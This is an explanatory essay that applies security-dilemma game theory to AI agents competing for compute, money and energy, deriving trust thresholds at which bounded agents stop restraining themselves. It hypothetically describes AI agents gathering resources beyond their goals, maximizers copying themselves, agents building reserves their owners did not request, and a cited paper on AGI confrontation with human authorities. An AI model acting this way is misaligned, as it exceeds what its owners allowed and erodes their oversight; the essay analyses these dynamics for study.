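# How a few unbounded maximizers among AI agents change the incentives of bounded ones

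## Bounded agents, maximizers and the fear between them

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. They write and run programs, spend money, and deal with people and with one another. Almost everything they do uses computing power ("compute"), energy or money. Bounded agents have goals that a limited amount of these resources can satisfy, while maximizers always benefit from having more. When both draw on the same supply, bounded agents may gather more than they need simply because they fear the maximizers. Political scientists have studied much the same problem among states for decades, and game theorists have reduced it to a small table of payoffs.

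Suppose a hundred agents share a data center's compute and electricity and a common pool of money. Ninety-nine have bounded goals, such as running a company's payroll or keeping a library catalogue in order, and have no use for extra compute once their work is done. The other wants to make a trading account as large as possible, and no agent can tell which of the others is this maximizer. If nobody worried, the ninety-nine would take what they need and stop. But a rival may buy the electricity that an agent was counting on for next month, and a payroll agent that stockpiles compute as a precaution looks to its neighbors much like the maximizer they fear. The example raises the questions of whether one maximizer in a hundred is enough to make the others hoard, and whether they would hoard even without one if they believed it was there.

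### Goals with and without a ceiling

A *bounded agent* has the utility function *u*(*r*) = min(*r*, *c*), where *r* is the amount of resources it holds when the time comes to use them and *c* is the amount its goal needs. Its utility rises with each unit until it holds *c*, then stays constant. A *maximizer* has *u*(*r*) = *r*, so its utility rises with every unit. If *c* = 10, both agents gain the same utility from the tenth unit, but only the maximizer gains any from the eleventh.

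Real goals seldom level off so abruptly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training AI systems toward a smooth version, *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*), where *w* is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01, the agent reaches 98 percent of its maximum utility by $400, and everything above $1,000, up to the whole universe, adds less than one part in twenty thousand of that maximum. It would take a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe. Such an agent still prefers one more dollar to none, but almost any cost or risk deters it from pursuing more, so it counts as bounded here.

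Thornley and MacAskill want agents like this because a small payment could buy off a misaligned one. In an early attempt to build them, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*) trained four language models on a written self-description in which money and compute have steeply diminishing value. On the main benchmark, the two Gemma models came close to a model that had the description in its context, while the two Qwen models improved much less. A rival that knew only the training text therefore could not tell how bounded a particular agent had become.

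Compute, energy and money help with nearly any goal, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this old observation precise. An agent in a given position can bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, and a stronger position lets it bring about more of them. Tarsney proves that if one position widens that set in every direction, as a larger stock of an all-purpose resource roughly does, an agent with a randomly drawn goal will choose that position with probability 1. He concedes that real options rarely meet this condition, since most choices open some possibilities and close others, and that supposing money helps with *every* end takes a fair amount of idealization.

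The theorem also doesn't apply to a bounded agent that is already sure of getting its *c* units. If an agent can guarantee its favorite outcome, no position widens its options in every direction, because no probability can exceed 1. The bounded agent therefore has no reason to gather more, but other agents can take that certainty away.

Suppose a bounded agent whose utility has a ceiling of *c* = 10 holds exactly 10 units and assigns probability *q* to a rival's taking 5 of them. Its expected utility is 10(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 10 − 5*q*. With 5 more units in reserve it would have 10 even if the rival took 5, so the reserve is worth 5*q* to it. The reserve is worth nothing at *q* = 0. At *q* = 0.2 it is worth one unit of utility, and the agent will gather it if doing so reduces its utility by less than that. The ceiling is still 10, assuming that a bounded goal stays bounded. The agent wants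 units above the ceiling only as protection, and how many it wants depends on what it expects its neighbors to take.

### The security dilemma

Measures that protect one agent can threaten another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account of this problem among states, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid a neighbor's coast or cut off its trade. States have few measures that, like bars on a house's windows, threaten only intruders. They also seek control of supplies beyond their borders, since no authority guarantees access to them in wartime. Jervis counts this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. The payroll agent that buys up spare compute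 is in roughly the same position.

How bad the dilemma gets depends on the *offense–defense balance*, which is how easy it is to take resources compared with holding on to them. Jervis suggests asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. If less is enough, security seekers can make themselves safe with modest reserves, and an arms race dies down by itself because each response is smaller than the move that provoked it. If it takes more, each side keeps adding reserves in response to the other. The dilemma also depends on whether striking first gives an advantage. If it does, waiting for clear evidence about a rival becomes dangerous in itself.

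Fear is only one motive for expansion. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in a summary of his theory in GW Research (2011), separates *security seekers*, which want only to keep what they have, from *greedy* states, which want to change the status quo in their favor. A state is usually unsure which kind it faces, but seldom wholly ignorant. The United States, for example, worries far more about a possible Iranian bomb than about Britain's existing arsenal. In Glaser's view, even two security seekers can end up at war, and the danger is greatest when attacking is easy and preparing to defend looks just like preparing to attack. The two motives also call for different responses. The standard advice, as Glaser puts it in *Fear Factor* (2024), is to deter a greedy state, but a show of strength can make a merely insecure state feel more threatened, which is the security dilemma.

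Bounded agents correspond to Glaser's security seekers, and maximizers to his greedy types. The second match is loose because Glaser's greedy states can vary in how determined they are to expand, while a maximizer never has enough.

### The game between two agents

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) ran a laboratory test of a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, and their payoffs fit bounded agents and maximizers well. Two agents choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Each can *accumulate*, gathering more resources than its goal needs, or *restrain*, leaving the extra resources alone.

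| Outcome for the agent | Bounded agent | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| It alone accumulates | 1 | 2 |
| Both accumulate | 0 | 0 |
| It alone restrains | −1 | −1 |

A bounded agent does best when neither it nor its rival accumulates resources. Its second-best outcome is to accumulate alone, which keeps it safe but wastes effort on resources it has no use for and loses the benefits of cooperation. It does worse if both accumulate, because competition harms both and neither gains an advantage. The worst outcome is to show restraint while its rival accumulates, which leaves it exposed. A maximizer ranks the last two outcomes the same way but reverses the first two, because it prefers the extra resources to cooperation.

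When two bounded agents interact, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to show restraint, it gets 2 from restraint and 1 from accumulation, so it shows restraint. If it expects the other to accumulate, it gets −1 from restraint and 0 from accumulation, so it accumulates. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone. Mutual accumulation is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for both. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who would all rather share a stag than chase a rabbit but desert the hunt if they suspect that someone else will.

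Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting the bad equilibrium aside where trust is high, because players who trust each other are unlikely to settle on the worse of two stable outcomes. This is plausible for two players who can watch each other's first move, but less obvious for a hundred strangers. Planners can also overlook the good equilibrium. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which compared three cases: Britain builds alone and gains a defensive advantage, Russia builds alone and gains an offensive one, or both spend a good deal of money on building and end up no better off. The memorandum left out the case in which neither builds, so building was the only answer left.

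A maximizer accumulates regardless of what it expects its rival to do. If the rival restrains itself, the maximizer gets 2 by accumulating and 1 by restraining itself; if the rival accumulates, the maximizer gets 0 by accumulating and −1 by restraining itself. Reassuring it doesn't help, because it doesn't accumulate out of fear. A bounded agent that knows it faces a maximizer will accumulate too, and both will get 0. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper, finds a similar pattern between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. The two sides can reach a peaceful or a hostile equilibrium, depending partly on their expectations, but the peaceful one disappears if the AI stands to gain from a fight.

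The choice is hardest for a bounded agent that does not know whether its rival is also bounded. It depends on the agent's *trust*, the probability it assigns to the rival being bounded. The agent does better to show restraint if its trust is above some threshold, and to accumulate otherwise.

### The share, and beliefs about the share

The *share* is the actual fraction of maximizers in the population, one in a hundred in the example. The share, what agents believe it is, and what they believe others believe it is can all differ completely, though they are easy to confuse.

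Suppose all hundred agents are bounded, but each is convinced that most of the others are maximizers. They all accumulate, even though none of them is a maximizer. Now suppose ten of the hundred are maximizers and nobody suspects it. The ninety bounded agents restrain themselves, and the maximizers collect a payoff of 2 each time they meet one of them. In both cases, the bounded agents' beliefs about the others determine what they do. The actual share of maximizers determines what happens to them afterwards, and it can correct their beliefs only through evidence the maximizers leave behind.

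All hundred agents could end up accumulating even if all were bounded and each correctly believed that the others were too. This could happen if each thought the others were suspicious, because a suspicious bounded agent accumulates, and the best reply to accumulation is to accumulate. Jervis describes how a group might reach this point. A hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, which makes them more likely to desert and so makes his own desertion more reasonable.

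People misjudge this third layer in practice. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that a country with no plans for aggression had no reason to fear the treaty. People who reason this way assume the other side knows they are peaceful, so they take its alarm as proof of bad intentions when the other side may only be afraid.

Even when everyone knows the share of maximizers, a bounded agent's chance of facing one depends on how many rivals it relies on. Suppose one agent in a hundred is a maximizer. A bounded agent that deals with one randomly chosen rival has about a 1 percent chance of meeting the maximizer. If it depends on ten rivals, the chance is about 10 percent. If it depends on all ninety-nine, as each hunter does when a single deserter lets the stag escape, the chance is 100 percent.

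### How far AI agents resemble states

The comparison between AI agents and states is imperfect in several ways. Glaser's theory treats each state as a single rational actor, which he admits is inaccurate, and a software agent may well fit that description better than a government does. But software is easy to copy, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). If one agent in a hundred is a maximizer and it makes ninety-eight copies of itself, half of all the agents are then maximizers, unless the copies count as one agent. Forethought observes that this depends on how much each copy cares about resources that go to the others. Agents also act fast. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms set off a trillion-dollar market plunge within minutes. Agents' code may be open to inspection,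 unlike a government's intentions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies agents that can run a rival's program to see what it will do, though this may take more resources than it is worth, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that standard equilibrium concepts may be less relevant to agents this transparent. Agents also have human owners. Jervis feared that a state content today might have new leaders tomorrow; an owner might reprogram an agent's preferences, a possibility that *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) notes that owner and agent may face different limits on their resources, so an agent may build up a reserve that its owner would not have asked for.

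## The view that restraint holds until doubt passes a threshold

A bounded agent that cannot tell whether its neighbor is a maximizer must still choose between accumulating and restraining itself. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (Princeton University Press, 2010), Glaser argues that neither choice is right for states in general. When no authority stands above states, a rational state should compete in some circumstances and cooperate in others. He disagrees with a common view among realists, the scholars who put power at the center of relations between states, that the lack of such an authority forces even peaceful states to seek security at each other's expense. Applied to AI agents, Glaser's view implies that a few maximizers change nothing until a bounded agent's doubt about its rival passes a threshold, which depends on what the agent stands to lose.

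### What a state has to weigh

Glaser's theory has three kinds of variables, the first of which is the state's own motives, security or greed. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the shape of its utility function, which determines whether it prefers mutual restraint to accumulating alone. A maximizer can decide without knowing anything about its rival, so the other two kinds of variables matter mostly to bounded agents.

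Material variables come second. They include power, meaning the resources a state can turn into military force, but in GW Research Glaser calls it a grave mistake to consider power alone. A weaker state can be safe if defending is easy enough. His main example is the United States and China. The Pacific Ocean separates them and both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so each can protect its vital interests even if the other grows richer. An AI agent's power is its stock of compute, money and energy, and how easily it can defend that stock depends on the terms on which it holds it. If a payroll agent has a tenth of a rival's money but an enforceable contract for next month's compute, the rival's wealth hardly threatens it, whereas if it buys compute by the hour at auction, the rival can outbid it.

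The third kind of variable is information, especially what the state knows about its adversary's motives. Glaser traces some of the deepest disagreements in American foreign policy to this variable. Cold War hawks believed that the Soviet Union wanted to expand and favored more arms to deter it, while doves believed that it acted largely out of insecurity and favored policies that would reassure it. An AI agent might know who built its rival, what text its developers trained it on and how it behaved last week. The agent may still know little about its rival's motives, since Dhoot and colleagues found that the same training text made some models much more risk-averse than others.

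No single variable determines whether a state should compete or cooperate. Glaser accepts that competition, and even war, can be a security seeker's best strategy, and that joining a dangerous arms race may still be better than staying out of it. But he thinks states often choose wrongly. In his view, Germany's naval race against Britain at the start of the twentieth century, Japan's against the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision in the 1970s to put several warheads on each missile all left the states that chose them less secure than the available alternatives would have. He judges these cases in hindsight, and someone who reads the other side's motives differently could dispute each of them. His theory concerns what a rational state should do, so a state that competes when it should have cooperated has made a mistake, and its behavior is not a counterexample to the theory.

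### Deriving the threshold

Glaser's argument is verbal. Kydd's model, with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used in their experiment, makes it possible to say exactly how much doubt is too much. Write *R* for the payoff when both agents restrain, *T* for accumulating alone, *P* for mutual accumulation and *S* for restraining alone. A bounded agent has *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. Let *t* be its trust in the rival, and suppose for now that a bounded rival would restrain. A maximizer accumulates in any case. The agent then expects

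- *tR* + (1 − *t*)*S* if it restrains, and
- *tT* + (1 − *t*)*P* if it accumulates.

Restraint is at least as good when *t*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *t*)(*P* − *S*). The left side is what the agent gains by restraining with a bounded rival, multiplied by the chance that it has one. The right side is what it loses by restraining in front of a maximizer, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for *t* gives the trust threshold:

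*t* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, both differences equal 1 and the threshold is one half. The agent restrains itself as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be bounded. If the payoff from being exploited drops from −1 to *S* = −9, the threshold rises to 9/10, and the agent abandons restraint once it believes the share of maximizers is above 10 percent.

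| Case | *R* − *T* | *P* − *S* | Trust threshold | Largest believed share at which the agent restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Being exploited costs 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Being exploited costs 99 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Restraint pays little extra | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 9% |

A small share of maximizers matters only where exploitation would do a bounded agent great harm. If the agent deals with a single rival and knows that one agent in a hundred is a maximizer, it will hoard only if the harm from being exploited is more than 99 times the benefit of mutual restraint. The harm falls far short of that for a catalogue agent that would finish its work a day late, but it might be large enough for a payroll agent whose owner would shut it down after one missed payday.

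In the last row, exploitation by a rival would not be disastrous for the agent, but the agent gets almost as much from accumulating alone (*T* = 1.9) as from mutual restraint (*R* = 2), so it has little reason to run even a modest risk. The threshold depends on the loss from exploitation *relative to* the benefit of mutual restraint. Where spare compute is cheap to store and easy to resell, that benefit may be slight, and a fairly small share of maximizers then ends restraint even without the threat of a large loss.

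In the formula, motives determine the order of the payoffs, material circumstances determine the distances between them, and information determines *t*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same cutoff in different notation. They point out that the mathematics is the same whether the probability of a bad rival is the true frequency or a belief that the other side holds for whatever reason. The threshold therefore applies to the believed share of bad rivals.

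Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint either, because mutual accumulation remains an equilibrium. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that its rival is bounded but thinks a bounded rival has only a 50 percent chance of showing restraint. It then expects restraint with probability 0.45, which is below the one half needed to justify its own restraint under the original payoffs, so it accumulates.

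Restraint also requires both agents to trust each other. Suppose everyone knows that agent A is bounded, but A thinks agent B is 60 percent likely to be a maximizer. A therefore accumulates. B is in fact bounded and has no doubts about A, but it can work out that A will accumulate, so it accumulates too.

The calculation so far assumes that the two agents move simultaneously. If one moves first and the other sees the move before replying, restraint often becomes easier. Suppose a bounded second agent answers restraint with restraint and accumulation with accumulation. The first agent then can't get *T* by accumulating alone, so it compares the risk of restraint with *P*. With the original payoffs, it restrains if 2*t* − (1 − *t*) ≥ 0, so the threshold falls from one half to one third. If being exploited has a payoff of −9, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, so the first agent still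 restrains when it believes that up to about 18 percent of agents are unbounded maximizers.

This depends on the second agent seeing correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let it mistake restraint for accumulation with some probability. With the original payoffs, an error rate of one in ten changes little, and the first agent still restrains itself up to a believed share of maximizers of 63 percent instead of 67. When exploitation is very harmful, the same error rate lowers that threshold from 18 percent to 9, slightly below its level when the two agents moved simultaneously. An AI agent that can read its neighbor's resource logs is better off than one that has to guess, but if exploitation would be very harmful and the logs are unreliable, it might do better without them.

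### Possibility and probability

Offensive realists, who hold that states must compete for power whatever they think of each other, reject this way of calculating. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argued in an interview for *Conversations in International Relations* (2006) that states can hurt each other, can't know what others will intend years from now, and have no higher authority to call for help. In his view, the only safe course for a state is to be so strong that no other dares attack it. He accepts that states will miss some chances for peace as a result.

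Sebastian Rosato made the argument most thoroughly, and a short version appears in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they want to keep them secret and can lie about them. Outsiders cannot easily infer those plans from the state's character. Historians with the archives open still disagree about whether Imperial Germany sought security or hegemony, and a state that seeks security may decide to eliminate its rivals to get it. Behavior is also hard to interpret. Great powers seldom disarm by much, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not agree on which weapons were defensive. States also have reasons to hide aggressive aims or, if they are peaceful, to look tough. Even if a state learned its rival's current intentions, new leaders could change them.

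Much of this applies to AI agents, and some of it applies more strongly, because an owner can replace an agent overnight under the same name. Like an aggressive state, an agent that aims to exploit others has reason to look harmless.

Dale Copeland, another offensive realist, draws the strongest conclusion from this uncertainty. As Yoder and Haynes summarize him, states have to behave as if they were certain of each other's hostility, however unlikely exploitation may be. If that is right, no level of trust short of certainty is enough for restraint. Every bounded agent would start accumulating if one agent in a million were a maximizer, or even if the agents only thought one might be.

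The best reply comes from Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997), which observes that the absence of a higher authority does not by itself lead to constant competition. That conclusion depends mostly on a further assumption, that states respond to the mere *possibility* of conflict and not to its *probability*. Brooks lists three reasons these realists give for the assumption: losing a war is disastrous, intentions are uncertain and can change, and only a state's own precautions are sure to protect it. He argues that all three may be true without compelling a rational state to plan for the worst case. They are reasons for caution, and an agent that weighs probabilities already takes them into account.

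Worst-case thinking corresponds to the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the game between two agents, the worst outcome of restraint is −1 and the worst outcome of accumulation is 0, so a minimax agent accumulates. Its level of trust makes no difference, whether 0.2 or 0.999999, because the rule does not use probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that one agent in a hundred is a maximizer and that the bounded ones restrain. Its expected payoff is 1.97 from restraint and 0.99 from accumulation, so by accumulating it gives up about half of the expected payoff available to it to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing one unit.

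An offensive realist can answer that −1 is the wrong number because states can be destroyed, and the trust threshold does approach 1 as the harm from exploitation grows without limit. The most charitable reading of the position within Kydd's model is that offensive realists take *P* − *S* to be practically infinite. But that requires accumulation to be safe, which Glaser denies. In GW Research he warns that an overreaction to China's military growth could start a chain reaction in which both sides exaggerate their insecurity and war becomes more likely. If competition can end in the same disaster as exploitation, then *P* falls along with *S* and the difference between them shrinks. Suppose exploitation leaves an agent with −9 and the danger in mutual accumulation lowers *P* from 0 to −4. The threshold then drops from 0.9 to 5/6, and the agent should show restraint as long as it believes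 that no more than about 17 percent of the other agents are unbounded maximizers, up from 10 percent.

Constant preparation also has a downside that a single round of the game does not include. Brooks stresses that a state's economy pays for its future forces, so a state that always puts readiness first may be weaker in twenty years. North Korea and, until the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union made that choice. Britain leaned toward protecting its economy in the mid-1930s, and later events showed that this choice can also go wrong. An AI agent that spends its working budget on spare compute does less of the work that earns it a budget, and may be less able to protect itself later.

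Mearsheimer himself uses cost-benefit analysis to judge policy. Interviewers for *Conversations in International Relations* asked whether his own logic justified a preventive war against Iraq, since no one could be sure that its weapons would never reach terrorists. He agreed that certainty was impossible, but said that his analysis had favored containment by a wide margin. He did not contradict himself, because containment is still a form of competition. But he did accept an unlikely danger because the harm of removing it outweighed the benefit, as a bounded agent following the threshold would.

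Mearsheimer and Rosato have since given a more interesting answer in *How States Think* (2023). They argue that a state is rational if it acts on credible theories after proper deliberation, and that it doesn't have to maximize expected utility. Their reason, as quoted in a review in The American Conservative, is that the probabilities would have to be objective, and in world politics "information is scarce and unreliable." On this account the trust threshold can't be applied, because nobody can give *t* a value.

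This goes too far as a general objection. An agent only needs to know whether *t* is above or below the threshold, and if the threshold is one half, a rough judgment will usually do. Ignorance is also no reason to lean toward the worst. Glaser argued in a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that a state that learns nothing new from a rival's military forces should not change its estimate of the rival's motives, and that assuming the worst can lead to needlessly provocative policies. But the objection is a serious one where exploitation would be very harmful. If the threshold is 0.99, an agent has to tell 98 percent trust from 99.5 percent, and few agents have grounds for such a fine distinction. A small share of unbounded maximizers could therefore matter in just the cases where it is hardest to know whether it does. AI agents may be better off than states here, since thousands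 of copies of one model can leave a long record of conduct from which to estimate a frequency, though a newly trained model has no such record.

Rosato's critics replied in the same journal, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*, and the debate continues. Part of it concerns how people actually behave, and offensive realism has a stronger case there. Yoder and Haynes call it incoherent as a theory of rational choice but think it may describe real leaders well, and the subjects in their experiment cooperated less than Kydd's model implies. Brooks mentions research on how people judge risk that supports the same description. People will pay far more to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10, although the two reductions are the same size, and they often overestimate the chance of rare and dramatic events. An agent with these habits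 that treated a 5 percent share as if it were 15 would wrongly abandon restraint in the case where being exploited means a loss of 9. Even Kydd, in his textbook *International Relations Theory* (2015), considers the claim that states are rational clearly false as a description. For AI agents, such behavior depends partly on design, because developers have some influence over how their agents handle risk.

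### Whether there is a dilemma without greedy states

The opposite criticism is that Glaser and Jervis make too much of fear. In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", Randall Schweller asked why states that seek only their own survival should feel threatened by one another, since nobody needs locks where there has never been any crime. If states do feel threatened, some state must really be greedy, so their fear is not a misunderstanding and they are right to arm. On this argument, there is no security dilemma whether or not greedy states exist. As Glaser reports Schweller's view, when greedy states do exist there are only aggressors and those who have to resist them.

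Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) strengthens the criticism by explaining why mistakes should be rare. He argued that security seekers can usually recognize one another. Democracies in particular debate their policies in the open, and a government cannot easily stage such a debate to fool foreigners. In later work on spirals of fear, he similarly concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts," especially as information improves (quoted in Acemoglu and Wolitzky).

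Among AI agents, this view would imply that the actual share of maximizers matters and beliefs about it matter little. If all hundred agents in the data center were bounded, they would sooner or later find this out and stop hoarding. Continued hoarding would therefore be good evidence of a maximizer among them. Offensive realists take nearly the opposite position, that the actual share hardly matters because the thought of a maximizer is enough to cause hoarding.

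Although the two camps disagree, Mearsheimer quotes Schweller's remark about a world without crime with approval in *Conversations in International Relations*. He concludes that his own theory works only if states see some chance of a revisionist state, one that wants to change the status quo. Schweller's argument requires that such a state actually exist.

Glaser agrees with Mearsheimer on this point. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, he argues that uncertainty about motives and a security dilemma are together enough to produce competition, even if no state is predatory. He adds that recognizing security seekers, as Kydd describes, would not always end the competition, because a state known to be a pure security seeker may still attack out of fear. An AI agent could have a published, fully audited goal with a low ceiling and still alarm its neighbors if they thought it feared losing its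 compute.

Glaser concedes much more to the other half of the criticism, which concerns states that really are greedy, and here the objection is serious. He admits that a security seeker facing a greedy rival no longer has the preferences of a stag hunt. It now places some value on expansion as a means to safety, and fighting looks better if it might weaken the greedy state. He says unilateral concessions to a greedy state that already feels secure are always misguided.

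In the game between two agents, mutual accumulation is worth 0 to a bounded agent, whether its rival is bounded or a maximizer. Suppose instead that competing with a maximizer is worth 1, because it keeps the maximizer from growing. Accumulation now brings the bounded agent 1 against either kind of rival, and restraint brings it 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1. It restrains itself only if *t* is at least 2/3, up from 1/2, so the largest share of maximizers it can tolerate falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. Glaser reports that some of his game-theory colleagues objected to letting payoffs depend on the type of adversary, and he grants that a proper treatment needs a game with several periods. The direction of the change is still plausible, because if maximizers become more dangerous as they grow, the one-shot threshold understates the risk of restraint.

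Glaser does allow that when a greedy state is also insecure, a rival's restraint can calm it more than it tempts it. Schweller divides states sharply into the greedy and the fearful, so his account omits states that are both. But Glaser's argument does not apply to a maximizer, which accumulates whether or not it feels safe.

How much of Schweller's criticism holds depends on how quickly agents' beliefs become accurate. If bounded agents have time to watch one another, Kydd is probably right that most of them will recognize one another as bounded, and the actual share of unbounded maximizers will determine what happens in the long run. If they must decide today about next month's compute, among strangers, they will act on whatever trust they start with. More time may not help if agents can misread each other without knowing it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated version of the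 game, conflict between two peaceful players can remain common even when misperceptions become very rare.

### Two states, two types, two actions

The title of James Fearon's 2011 review of Glaser in *Security Studies*, "Two States, Two Types, Two Actions," lists the theory's main simplifications. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, whose model makes the same three, recommend the review as a constructive critique. Each simplification affects what a bounded agent can infer from the threshold.

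If an agent has only two actions, full restraint and full accumulation, its behavior flips when its trust crosses a threshold. Real agents can do something in between. An agent with a 5 percent doubt about its neighbor might keep a few days' reserve of compute, which protects it against the most likely losses and may be too small to frighten anyone. Behavior then changes gradually as trust falls, and a small share of maximizers leads to small reserves instead of none. The two-action model also leaves out bargaining. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) describes the puzzle that wars are costly yet keep recurring. Glaser acknowledges that his theory does not explain why states, including greedy ones, fail to reach compromises that would spare them a costly fight. A bounded agent might likewise pay a maximizer to leave its reserve alone, but it would need some way to enforce the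 deal, because the maximizer would still want the reserve after taking the money.

The restriction to two states matters more when the share of maximizers is small, because the risk of facing one grows with the number of rivals an agent relies on. Suppose exploitation causes a loss of 9, any one rival can inflict the full loss, and one agent in a hundred is a maximizer. With ten rivals the risk is 9.6 percent, just under the limit of 10, and the agent still restrains itself. With eleven it is 10.5 percent, and the agent accumulates. A share of maximizers that would be harmless between any two agents can therefore end restraint when an agent relies on more rivals, even if motives and the loss from exploitation stay the same.

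The restriction to two types hides differences among greedy actors and among peaceful ones. Elsewhere, Glaser describes four types of state, according to whether they are greedy and whether they seek security. Most of the agents that a bounded agent meets will probably be neither perfectly bounded nor pure maximizers, and a mildly greedy one might stop at a modest obstacle that a maximizer would use resources to remove.

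Bounded agents also differ in how much exploitation would harm them. Suppose the payroll agent, which buys compute at auction, restrains itself only if it believes that at least 90 percent of its rivals are bounded, while the catalogue agent, which can wait, has a threshold of 50 percent. If both believe that 12 percent of their rivals are maximizers, the payroll agent starts to accumulate and the catalogue agent does not. The catalogue agent was right to restrain itself when only the maximizers were a threat, but it now also has to account for a payroll agent that is accumulating defensively.

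## The view that a tiny share can set everyone accumulating

The payroll agent's defensive accumulation may make the catalogue agent accumulate too, but with only two kinds of bounded agent, the process soon stops. If there are many kinds, each with a slightly higher threshold for accumulating than the last, every agent that starts may be just enough to make the next one start. Some economists and philosophers conclude that one maximizer in a hundred, or even one in ten thousand, can set a whole population of bounded agents accumulating.

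### Dominators and moderates

The idea that a few aggressive people force everyone else to be aggressive is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13, Hobbes describes life without a government. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it "farther than their security requires." Others would happily stay "within modest bounds," but they would not survive for long if they only defended what they had while the conquerors gained power. They therefore have to expand too, and Hobbes thinks they should be allowed to, because their lives depend on it.

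The philosopher Gregory Kavka called the two groups *dominators* and *moderates* (Eggers 2011, *Hobbes and game theory revisited*). Dominators correspond roughly to maximizers, and moderates to bounded agents. One difference is that a dominator enjoys being superior to others, while a maximizer wants only the resources.

Following Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker, Eggers argues that no single game describes the state of nature, because the game depends on who meets whom. Two moderates play a stag hunt, which this literature usually calls an assurance game. Two dominators play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. A moderate and a dominator play what Dodds and Shoemaker call an *assurance dilemma*. The dominator attacks in any case, so a moderate who knows this attacks in self-defense, and both end up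 with their third-best outcome. The dominator would also have preferred mutual peace, its second-best outcome.

A moderate usually can't tell whether he has met a dominator or another moderate. Eggers thinks he will attack in either case, because attacking rules out the worst outcome, which is death or subjection. This is the minimax rule, which offensive realists also rely on. A moderate who weighed probabilities instead would hold back if dominators were rare enough and he expected other moderates to hold back too. So Hobbes's conclusion doesn't follow from a tiny share of dominators without a further argument.

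Eggers also doubts that Hobbes meant his argument to depend on the dominators. Hobbes introduces them with the word "Also," after defending striking first as a reasonable response to mutual distrust. In Eggers's reading, that distrust begins with competition for things that two people both need to survive and cannot share. Occasional local shortages are enough to make everyone wary.

AI agents could get into the same trouble without any maximizers. If a hundred bounded agents each need 10 units of compute and the data center can supply only 900, some will go short, so each has a reason to get its share early. Bounded goals remove the conflict only if the supply can meet all of them together. The effect of a few maximizers is easiest to see when there is enough for every bounded agent, because those agents then start with no reason to fear one another.

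### From one percent to everyone

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that if there is a small risk that the other side is aggressive, each side becomes a little more inclined to strike or arm. Each side knows this about the other, which makes it more inclined still. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, formalized this vicious circle in a theorem about two states that must decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Their model applies equally well to two agents drawn at random from a large population, each deciding whether to accumulate.

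The payoffs depend on three numbers. Accumulating lowers an agent's payoff by *c*, which no longer stands for the ceiling on what the agent needs. An agent that accumulates alone gains an advantage worth *m*, and one that is alone in restraining itself loses *d*. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | Rival accumulates | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accumulates | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| Agent restrains | −*d* | 0 |

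The cost *c* differs from agent to agent. Each agent knows its own cost but not its rival's, although everyone knows how costs are distributed in the population. For Baliga and Sjöström, the cost includes more than money. A leader who wants to reduce poverty gives up more by buying missiles than one who has no other plans for the budget, and outsiders can't easily see how much more. For a payroll agent, the cost would include the work it can't do while it buys, stores and guards spare compute.

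An agent whose cost is below *m* gains by accumulating if its rival restrains, and also if its rival accumulates, because its cost is below *d* too. Like the maximizer, it accumulates whatever it expects its rival to do. An agent whose cost lies between *m* and *d* ranks the four outcomes as a bounded agent does. Its trust threshold is (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *m*), so an agent with a cost near *m* must be almost certain that its rival will restrain before it does the same, while one with a cost near *d* needs very little assurance.

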